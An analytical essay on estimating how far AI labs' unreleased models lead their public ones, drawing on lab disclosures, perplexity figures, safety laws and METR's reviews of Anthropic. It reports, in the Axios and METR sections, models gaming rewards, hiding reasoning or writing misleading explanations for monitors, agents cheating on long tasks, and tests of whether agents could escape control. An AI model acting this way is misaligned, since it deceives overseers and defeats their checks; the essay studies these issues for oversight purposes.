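In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Fortune that the models in its labs were "not that far ahead of what the public has access to for free". The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* took this to mean that no big improvement was coming soon. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, saw it as confirmation that such models had reached a plateau.

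OpenAI released o1-preview three months later. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, o1 scores 142.5 and GPT-4o, which free users had at the time of the interview, scores 127. The 15.5-point gap is more than a year of progress at the usual pace.

Murati's remark could have been true in a narrower sense. OpenAI has since published a measure of how good its pretrained models were, and GPT-4o and o1 score the same on it. If she meant pretraining, the labs did have little that the public lacked. She may also have been counting only finished models, since o1 could have been months from completion in June. The remark is hard to defend only if "models" included prototypes, because reports of Q\* were already seven months old.

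She was explaining OpenAI's policy of releasing AI early so that people could get used to it, and a small gap between internal and released models made that policy look honest. Meanwhile Sam Altman and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, were promising major advances, which Scott expected that year. They were closer to the truth, but they had a reason to promise advances either way. None of the three gave a date or a score to check later, so outsiders had no good way to choose between their accounts.

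### Proofs by unreleased models

In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, in papers dated 4 December. The main result is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

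Checked proofs of previously unsolved problems are the best public evidence that labs have had abilities they weren't selling. Readers don't have to trust the lab to know that such a proof is correct, and the lab can't have copied the answer.

A published proof is only limited evidence of what the model can do. A lab could exaggerate how much of the work the AI did, or leave out how many attempts failed. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes putting open mathematical problems to its models for more than a year, but doesn't give the number of problems. Three hundred proofs from 1,000 problems would suggest a much more capable model than 300 from 100,000. The paper also doesn't give the cost, and a model that needs very expensive computing for each proof may be no use as a product.

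Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can score many of the answers. A model can therefore be far ahead in mathematics and only slightly ahead elsewhere. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 6.9 points higher than its best public one on the company's index, which is a solid lead but much smaller than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might suggest.

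When a proof shows that a lab's internal models are ahead of its public ones, that lead may also be short. OpenAI says the "groundbreaking results" began when it upgraded to a model with a pretraining score of about 0.76. GPT-6.2 Astra, which was on sale by late November, scores 0.761. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model built on the same pretraining, produced one of OpenAI's best-known results. If so, the public waited months at most for that ability.

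An outsider can test this by giving the best public model the same problem and the same hints. The test only works if the model's training data ends before the proof was published, since a later model may have been trained on it.

### What employees told Axios

Mills (2026), writing for Axios on 24 November 2026 in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening fast. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the report, both companies had unreleased models significantly more capable than anything on sale, with progress in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research that surprised their own researchers.

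The sources had two main worries about control. Models trained by reinforcement learning can learn to game the rewards instead of doing the task, and some advanced models seemed to hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations that would satisfy the people monitoring them.

Two dozen sources make it very unlikely that the story was invented, but they are not independent, since colleagues read the same internal messages and hear the same stories. People frightened by a model are also more likely to talk to a reporter than people who find it a modest improvement. Several of the sources told Axios they feared executives would put profit before safety, so at least some wanted to change what their employers were doing.

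Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back releases even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. In the replies reported by IBTimes UK and NDTV Profit, neither company denied having much stronger models. The lack of a denial is weak confirmation, because a company loses little when people think it has something better in reserve. However, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price before the market opened that day, which suggests the story wasn't good publicity, though other news could have moved them.

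Company disclosures support part of the report. OpenAI had published a score for an unreleased model two days earlier, and Anthropic published scores for three of its own ten days afterwards. Checking the claim that the models are hard to control would require access to the models, not just their scores.

### What perplexity measures

OpenAI's disclosure was an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree on limits to AI development based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen.

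Suppose the text has four tokens, and the model gives the ones that actually appear probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. Take the natural logarithm of each probability, drop the minus sign, and average the results:

(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 4 = 1.04

This average is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Raising e to the power of 1.04 gives the perplexity, 2.8. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

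OpenAI puts the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has 0.732. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 48% with the unreleased model. That is a small change for such a large difference in what the models can do. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

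The figures allow a rough estimate of how far OpenAI's internal model is ahead of its public ones. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The internal model's loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is a little over two months of progress at the new pace but about 16 months at the old one.

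Two months is the better estimate if the new pace lasts, but gw doubts that it will. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and Greg Brockman described GPT-5.5 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had saved up and used computing power that had been waiting for them. Progress would slow once it had caught up, and 0.029 would correspond to more than two months.

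In a footnote to the essay, OpenAI similarly attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term investment in research and computing. It gives automation a smaller part, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. This account is easier to believe because OpenAI could have impressed more people by giving AI most of the credit.

### How perplexity can mislead

A model's average loss per token depends on how it divides text into tokens. Suppose two models both give the word "unhappily" a probability of 25%. One treats it as a single token, so its loss per token is 1.39. The other splits it into "un" and "happily" and gives each piece a probability of 50%, so its average loss per token is 0.69. The second model seems twice as good, even though the predictions are equally good. Measuring loss per byte of text removes the problem, since both models have a total loss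 of 1.39 over the same nine bytes.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of this kind between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Microsoft avoided it by testing its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's own test set, with OpenAI's permission and the same division into tokens. The score was 0.819, close to that of the model underneath GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the only direct comparison between labs so far.

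OpenAI's test set is a sample of its internal code. OpenAI concedes that code is a poor guide to the abilities of its oldest models, and thezvi notes that the set is small. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it, which thezvi thinks is possible but unlikely. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers also point out that predicting text well isn't the same as being right.

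The larger problem for estimating a lab's lead is that loss ignores everything after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made this a main objection to OpenAI's proposal. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he used OpenAI's own models as the example:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
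| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. An outsider watching only the loss would also have missed the rise of reasoning models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do, not an upper one. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a lab has a strong model, but a lab whose loss is flat may still have something new.

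The score would become less trustworthy if labs adopted it as a limit, because they would want their loss to look high. Kaplan argues that a lab could arrange this easily, for example by changing how sharply it adjusts the model late in training. Customers don't pay for a low loss, and reinforcement learning could still bring the finished product up to the same standard. By contrast, to score badly on a broad index of abilities, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie.

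### The gap on Anthropic's chart

Kaplan published the losses of Anthropic's models from the first Claude onwards. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the values on the charts, including those for three internal models. These are the most useful figures a lab has published for outside observers, because they put internal and public models on the same scale.

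| Month, 2026 | Best public Claude | Its score | Internal model's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

The gap grew nearly sixfold in three months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, so Fable 5.2 was also the best public model on the chart. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. This favours Claude over OpenAI's models but doesn't affect comparisons between Claude models. The November model was the most capable one that Anthropic's staff were using, but the company could have had a better one still in training.

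Converting the 6.9-point lead into time again requires choosing a rate of progress. Anthropic's public models gained 9.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, or about 23 points a year. The internal model was about three and a half months ahead at that rate, and more than five months ahead at the 15.7 points a year Anthropic achieved before Mythos Preview.

Judging by loss, Fable 5.2 was about three months behind Anthropic's internal models. An internal model from August had a loss of 0.238, and Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has 0.237. But the August model scored 3.6 points lower on the index, presumably because it had less post-training or a less effective kind, so Anthropic didn't have the finished product for that whole time. Losses can't be compared between labs, since each uses its own data and units, so Anthropic's 0.225 in November doesn't make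 its model three times as good as OpenAI's at 0.732.

The December chart also revises Anthropic's mid-2026 scores, which had stayed between 161 and 162 from June to September. It gives June's Fable 5 a score of 169.9, and Fable 5.1 is 4.7 points higher. With the saturated tests removed, the index may now reflect an improvement that the old set couldn't measure. An outsider using the September figures would have thought Anthropic's research was slowing down.

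A disclosure on the same day cast doubt on another outside estimate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less. Outsiders had guessed about 10²⁷ for Mythos Preview. That model may be an exception, but if it isn't, the guess was at least ten times too high and better methods probably account for more of its improvement than size does. The claim helps Anthropic, which has been urging lawmakers since June to lower the computing threshold in AI safety laws to 10²⁵ FLOP, but it also helps rivals by showing them that they could catch up with fewer chips than they thought.

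### Prospectuses and securities law

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its risks, and investors can sue if the description is false. Anthropic said in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently delayed pretraining of a new model by more than a month. Amodei announced what seems to be the same delay on 30 November. Tech Trenches, otherwise scathing about the announcement, believes Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

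The prospectus doesn't give the original date or the new one. According to thezvi, it also says that Anthropic's call for the industry to slow down doesn't describe the company's own development or release plans.

Securities law can discourage disclosure too. A newly listed company that publishes an important number may have to explain why it wasn't in the prospectus. thezvi thought this would probably keep Anthropic from publishing its losses until a restricted period ended on 14 December. Anthropic published them on 4 December, so either the legal obstacle was smaller than it looked or the company accepted the risk.

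### What AI safety laws make labs report

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The law defines deployment as giving a third party access, so a lab that keeps a model in-house doesn't have to publish a report. Most of what developers must report about internal use is confidential. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is very similar, while the EU relies on its AI Act and a code of practice that developers can sign. The table is based on *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

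| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular information on internal models | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months | The same | A general description of the company's safety process |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
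| Other provisions | Protection for some whistleblowers | Developers must register every two years | Detailed report once a model reaches the market |

Both American laws shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury. Officials may pass the reports to other parts of government.

Both states require large developers to publish safety frameworks on their websites. These must explain how the company manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must publish any material change within 30 days. A sudden rewrite of the passage on internal use might therefore be a sign of a new model, although a company could also rewrite it for legal reasons.

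The whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who only uses a powerful internal model may not qualify. Some of the people who spoke to Axios could be in that position.

The laws may not apply to a given model. Both states count a model as frontier only if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心, and the duties on internal use cover frontier models. McCandlish says most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold. Anthropic could therefore in principle leave an equally strong model out of its quarterly summaries, though nothing suggests that it has.

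### What the reports would have to contain

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds other weaknesses. Both states require a lab to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The lab also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. It could assess a model in January, fine-tune it daily and connect it to new tools in February, and call each change minor. By March, the assessment would no longer match the model. Nobody checks the summaries against test results. New York's register lists the companies building frontier models, but not the models they have.

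In the EU, using a model inside a company can count as putting it into service, which would bring it under the AI Act. But a detailed report, with test results and a description of how the developer has used the model, is due only when the model goes on the market.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that labs report whenever their internal use of models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. Labs would describe how their internal models differ from their public ones in important areas, such as a jump in hacking ability, which is almost exactly the capability gap in words instead of points. They would also report the share of internal computing that goes to internal models. A sudden rise in that share would suggest that staff had a new model they much preferred to the public one.

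Such figures could tell competitors about a new training run long before the launch. The paper suggests giving the most sensitive details to regulators or auditors first and publishing some of them after a short delay. It accepts that reports are hard to verify, but argues that labs have little reason to mislead because a written record could later prove them wrong. That seems optimistic, since a record deters labs only if someone later compares it with what they had.

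Amodei has asked Congress for stronger rules. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) lists them as risk assessments before each training run and before internal use, public reports of serious incidents, and independent assessors with the same access as employees. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would have let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But it would have banned only the release of non-compliant models, not their use inside the lab, and officials can't request information about a model they don't know exists.

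The federal government may already know which labs have a finished model waiting, and for how long, while outsiders have to estimate both. Labs can show the government their top models before release under the voluntary scheme from June. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials would not release information about how the scheme works.

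## Checking outside estimates against what reviewers saw inside

METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, had access to leading labs twice in 2026. In February and March it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. From 12 August to 29 October it studied Anthropic alone, to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access and free tokens for using their models.

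### Four labs in early 2026

METR published the results of the first exercise on 19 May in its *Frontier Risk Report*. The report is mainly about whether AI agents could escape a company's control, but METR also had to establish what the agents could do. It used six benchmarks, information from the companies about how they use agents internally, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

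According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, as it was when rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws or making code run faster. They did much worse at work that needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent might do.

The difference between "days or weeks" and METR's public estimate of about 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 probably comes from the tasks used rather than from a large hidden advance. The longest task in METR's time-horizon test takes 30 hours, so the test couldn't have shown an ability to do weeks of work. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and METR found that they could complete tasks that would take people weeks. METR also caught agents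 cheating in some of the runs on long tasks that had looked like successes.

The four companies also told METR about the architecture of their models. METR concluded that, as of March, no company's most capable model could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. Outsiders who assumed that internal models worked much like public ones were right on this point.

METR's summary describes the four companies' models together and gives no scores that would quantify the capability gap. Anthropic's strongest model in those weeks was presumably Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had published its test results by the time METR reported. OpenAI and Meta also launched models in April that may have been the ones METR saw.

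METR argues for reviewing a whole company at regular intervals instead of each model when it launches. Such reviews would also help people track internal progress, because some strong models never launch.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the Anthropic review and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The information Anthropic supplied included scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training had become, figures for training compute and headcount, and the amount spent on running AI agents, according to METR's list, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

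The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic refused a small number of METR's requests for data, and that METR called the information it received "relatively narrow". Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. METR's estimate of the models' progress therefore seems to rest largely on scores that Anthropic produced.

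METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, a year brings about 23 months of progress at the old rate, with an interval of 18 to 34 months.

| What the estimate covers | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
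| Anthropic's models, without the newest unreleased ones | About 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across different methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

The 1.7 comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR said its figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference between the two is well within the margin of error. But Anthropic's published estimates had already been rising. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi.

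The 1.4 figure matters more for judging AI progress as a whole. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for why it is so much lower than 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other labs do, in which case the other labs' scores are inflated and 1.9 may be more accurate. Anthropic also caught up with rivals with Mythos Preview, which could contribute to the gap. On Epoch AI's public index, the top score rose only about 1.2 times as fast in the first half of 2026 as in 2025.

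The lowest estimate from the different methods, 1.1, leaves hardly any acceleration to explain. A confidence interval normally covers the uncertainty within one method, not the choice between methods, so the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 probably understates the uncertainty. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is wider.

### The models outsiders couldn't see

METR's report refers to three recent unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR also lists an unreleased model from 2022, which may be the early Claude that Anthropic chose not to deploy that year.

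Outsiders learned about Model 2 quickly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed the model in a risk report on 14 August and said it had no plans to release it. A list of releases would therefore not have included it. The names of Models 3 and 4 became public with METR's report on 5 November.

These are probably the three internal models on the chart Anthropic published in December, which dates them to August, September and November. If so, they gained 10.5 points between August and November, while the best public Claude gained 4.8. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but someone who saw only the public scores would have measured less than half the internal gain.

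The dates also show roughly how long customers wait for a public model as capable as one inside the lab. They got a model better than Model 2 when Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 53 to 83 days after Model 2 finished training. Model 3 was still 2.4 points ahead of the best public Claude when Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, at least 40 days after Model 3's training ended. Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models at the end of November, so the wait for a public model that matches Model 3 could be long.

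These waits are close to Buck's estimate that lab staff learn useful things roughly 2.5 months early, though Buck wasn't measuring how far ahead the models are.

### What sped Anthropic up

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, though compute may still have produced much of the progress. Suppose a lab quadruples its compute every year, and each quadrupling adds 8 points to its score. If the score rises by 15 points in the first year and 28 in the second, compute accounts for 8 points of each year's gain but none of the 13-point difference between them, because it grew at the same rate in both years.

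METR's finding about the pace of progress over a year makes it less likely that Mythos Preview's jump came only from an unusually large training run, as some outsiders had guessed. A single larger run should have raised the scores once, after which the old pace would have returned. The finding doesn't show how big any one model was, though.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration as of October 2026, perhaps 80%, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, an 80% share is 0.8 of the old pace, so without AI's help the company would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

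The employees METR interviewed said that AI mostly assists human researchers. According to the Associated Press report in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR wrote that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which METR took to mean that such contributions could come soon.

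METR thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. The launch record fits this view, since Anthropic was already launching models faster before coding agents became good. METR's findings also support Ethan Mollick's conclusion that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, though launch counts alone were weak evidence for it.

METR's finding may not apply to other labs. OpenAI says automation played only a smaller part in its recent pretraining gains, but both accounts could be right because pretraining loss and AECI measure different things. No reviewer has published a comparable study of OpenAI.

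### Where outsiders were right and wrong

Until September, the public scores seemed to show that Mythos Preview had given Anthropic a one-time jump, after which progress returned to its old pace. thezvi always doubted this but calls it a valid claim for anyone who looked only at public models. Anthropic's own published scores supported the claim, but by METR's measure it was wrong about progress inside the company.

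The missing internal models were one reason. Another was that the index had too few hard tests left, so the scores Anthropic published in September don't seem to reflect an improvement that appears on its December chart. Outsiders could have suspected this problem but not corrected for it.

Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. That is well below METR's central estimate, although the top of Greenblatt's range meets the bottom of METR's. METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either, which makes the finding slightly more credible because people are less likely to read a change they don't expect into ambiguous data.

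*METR Time Horizons* argued that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It said growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, because labs had been making quick gains by spending more on reinforcement learning and could not keep this up once it took a sizeable share of their computing. At Anthropic, no slowdown had appeared by October, at least on AECI, and METR saw no evidence of a serious obstacle in the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident in that conclusion, having changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the review. The forecast could still come true in 2027.

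Cautious outsiders did better. After Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's tests, Understanding AI rightly concluded from those tests that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

Todd looked for acceleration in the revenue of leading AI companies. Excluding Google's Gemini, their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow 8-fold in 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company grew faster. The same composition effect distorts launch counts. Todd left open whether Anthropic could keep up its rate once it made up most of the total.

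METR also published its own outside estimate before the review ended, in a mid-2026 note whose title gives the uplift to Anthropic's researchers as "plausibly >2x". The estimate is for the output of individual researchers, which can rise much faster than a company's progress.

People who relied on Anthropic's public statements would have guessed too low. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested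 that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The public wording was literally true, like Mira Murati's 2024 remark that OpenAI's internal models were "not that far ahead", but the same wording would also have been true of a speedup of 1.2. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi had praised the August document for disclosing much that Anthropic didn't have to, presuming that the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

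The exact figure mattered to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR read the review and the policy and thought the company had already crossed that threshold. A company in that position has a reason to prefer "not yet two" to "about two", even if its researchers are honestly unsure.

### Reasons to doubt the figure

The index consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check, and METR acknowledges that it may overstate the real improvement. The review of four labs also found that agents were strong where progress was easy to verify and weak where the work needed judgement. Reinforcement learning favours tasks that are easy to check, so a lab that uses more of it should improve fastest on the kind of tasks in the index. METR therefore limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", but headlines about Anthropic moving twice as fast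 tend to omit that limit.

The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speedup. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% higher than the one METR measured for the earlier period, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6, which is still an acceleration. The top score on Epoch AI's index began rising faster in April 2024, near the start of METR's comparison period, so the field as a whole wasn't slow in those years. A slow baseline would have to be specific to Anthropic, which is possible.

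The staff polls are the weakest evidence. In informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR gave the polls very little weight because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

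If half the time between having an idea and getting a result is spent waiting for experiments to run on chips, and AI makes the other half 12 times faster, the whole process takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time, which is 1.85 times as fast. The 50% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows that a claimed twelvefold gain and a measured doubling don't contradict each other.

METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey on similar grounds in its May review of the company's February risk report. It found that the survey gave little evidence about overall risk, objected to the sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR lists the interviews and surveys as consistent with a doubling of pace, but almost any real speedup would be consistent with them.

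### The redactions

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it. METR could say that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on that material. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

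The removals probably didn't change the headline estimate, since METR was free to publish its own conclusions. But readers can't check how METR weighed the hidden evidence, much of which was open to more than one interpretation. METR wrote that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine the evidence. The 80% credited to AI is the hardest figure to check because there is little public evidence about it, while readers can compare the estimate of pace with Anthropic's published scores.

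Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions on the day METR published. McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said it would be wrong to reveal exactly what drives the speedup, because the information is commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. McCandlish thought Anthropic had made the right call on this trade-off, but said the company was still assessing it. McCandlish also said that METR had been completely independent and that many of its conclusions matched McCandlish's own.

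The defence is reasonable for training methods, which rivals could copy within months. It is harder to assess for the analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic also redacted, according to thezvi. Knowing what does and doesn't limit progress would help competitors decide where to spend money. It is also the information outsiders would most need to judge whether Anthropic's pace will keep rising. METR's own view of the bottlenecks changed several times in eleven weeks.

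Some secrets also turned out to be less sensitive than they had seemed. METR saw pretraining data during its review, and a month after the report Anthropic published its models' pretraining losses, where rivals could read them.
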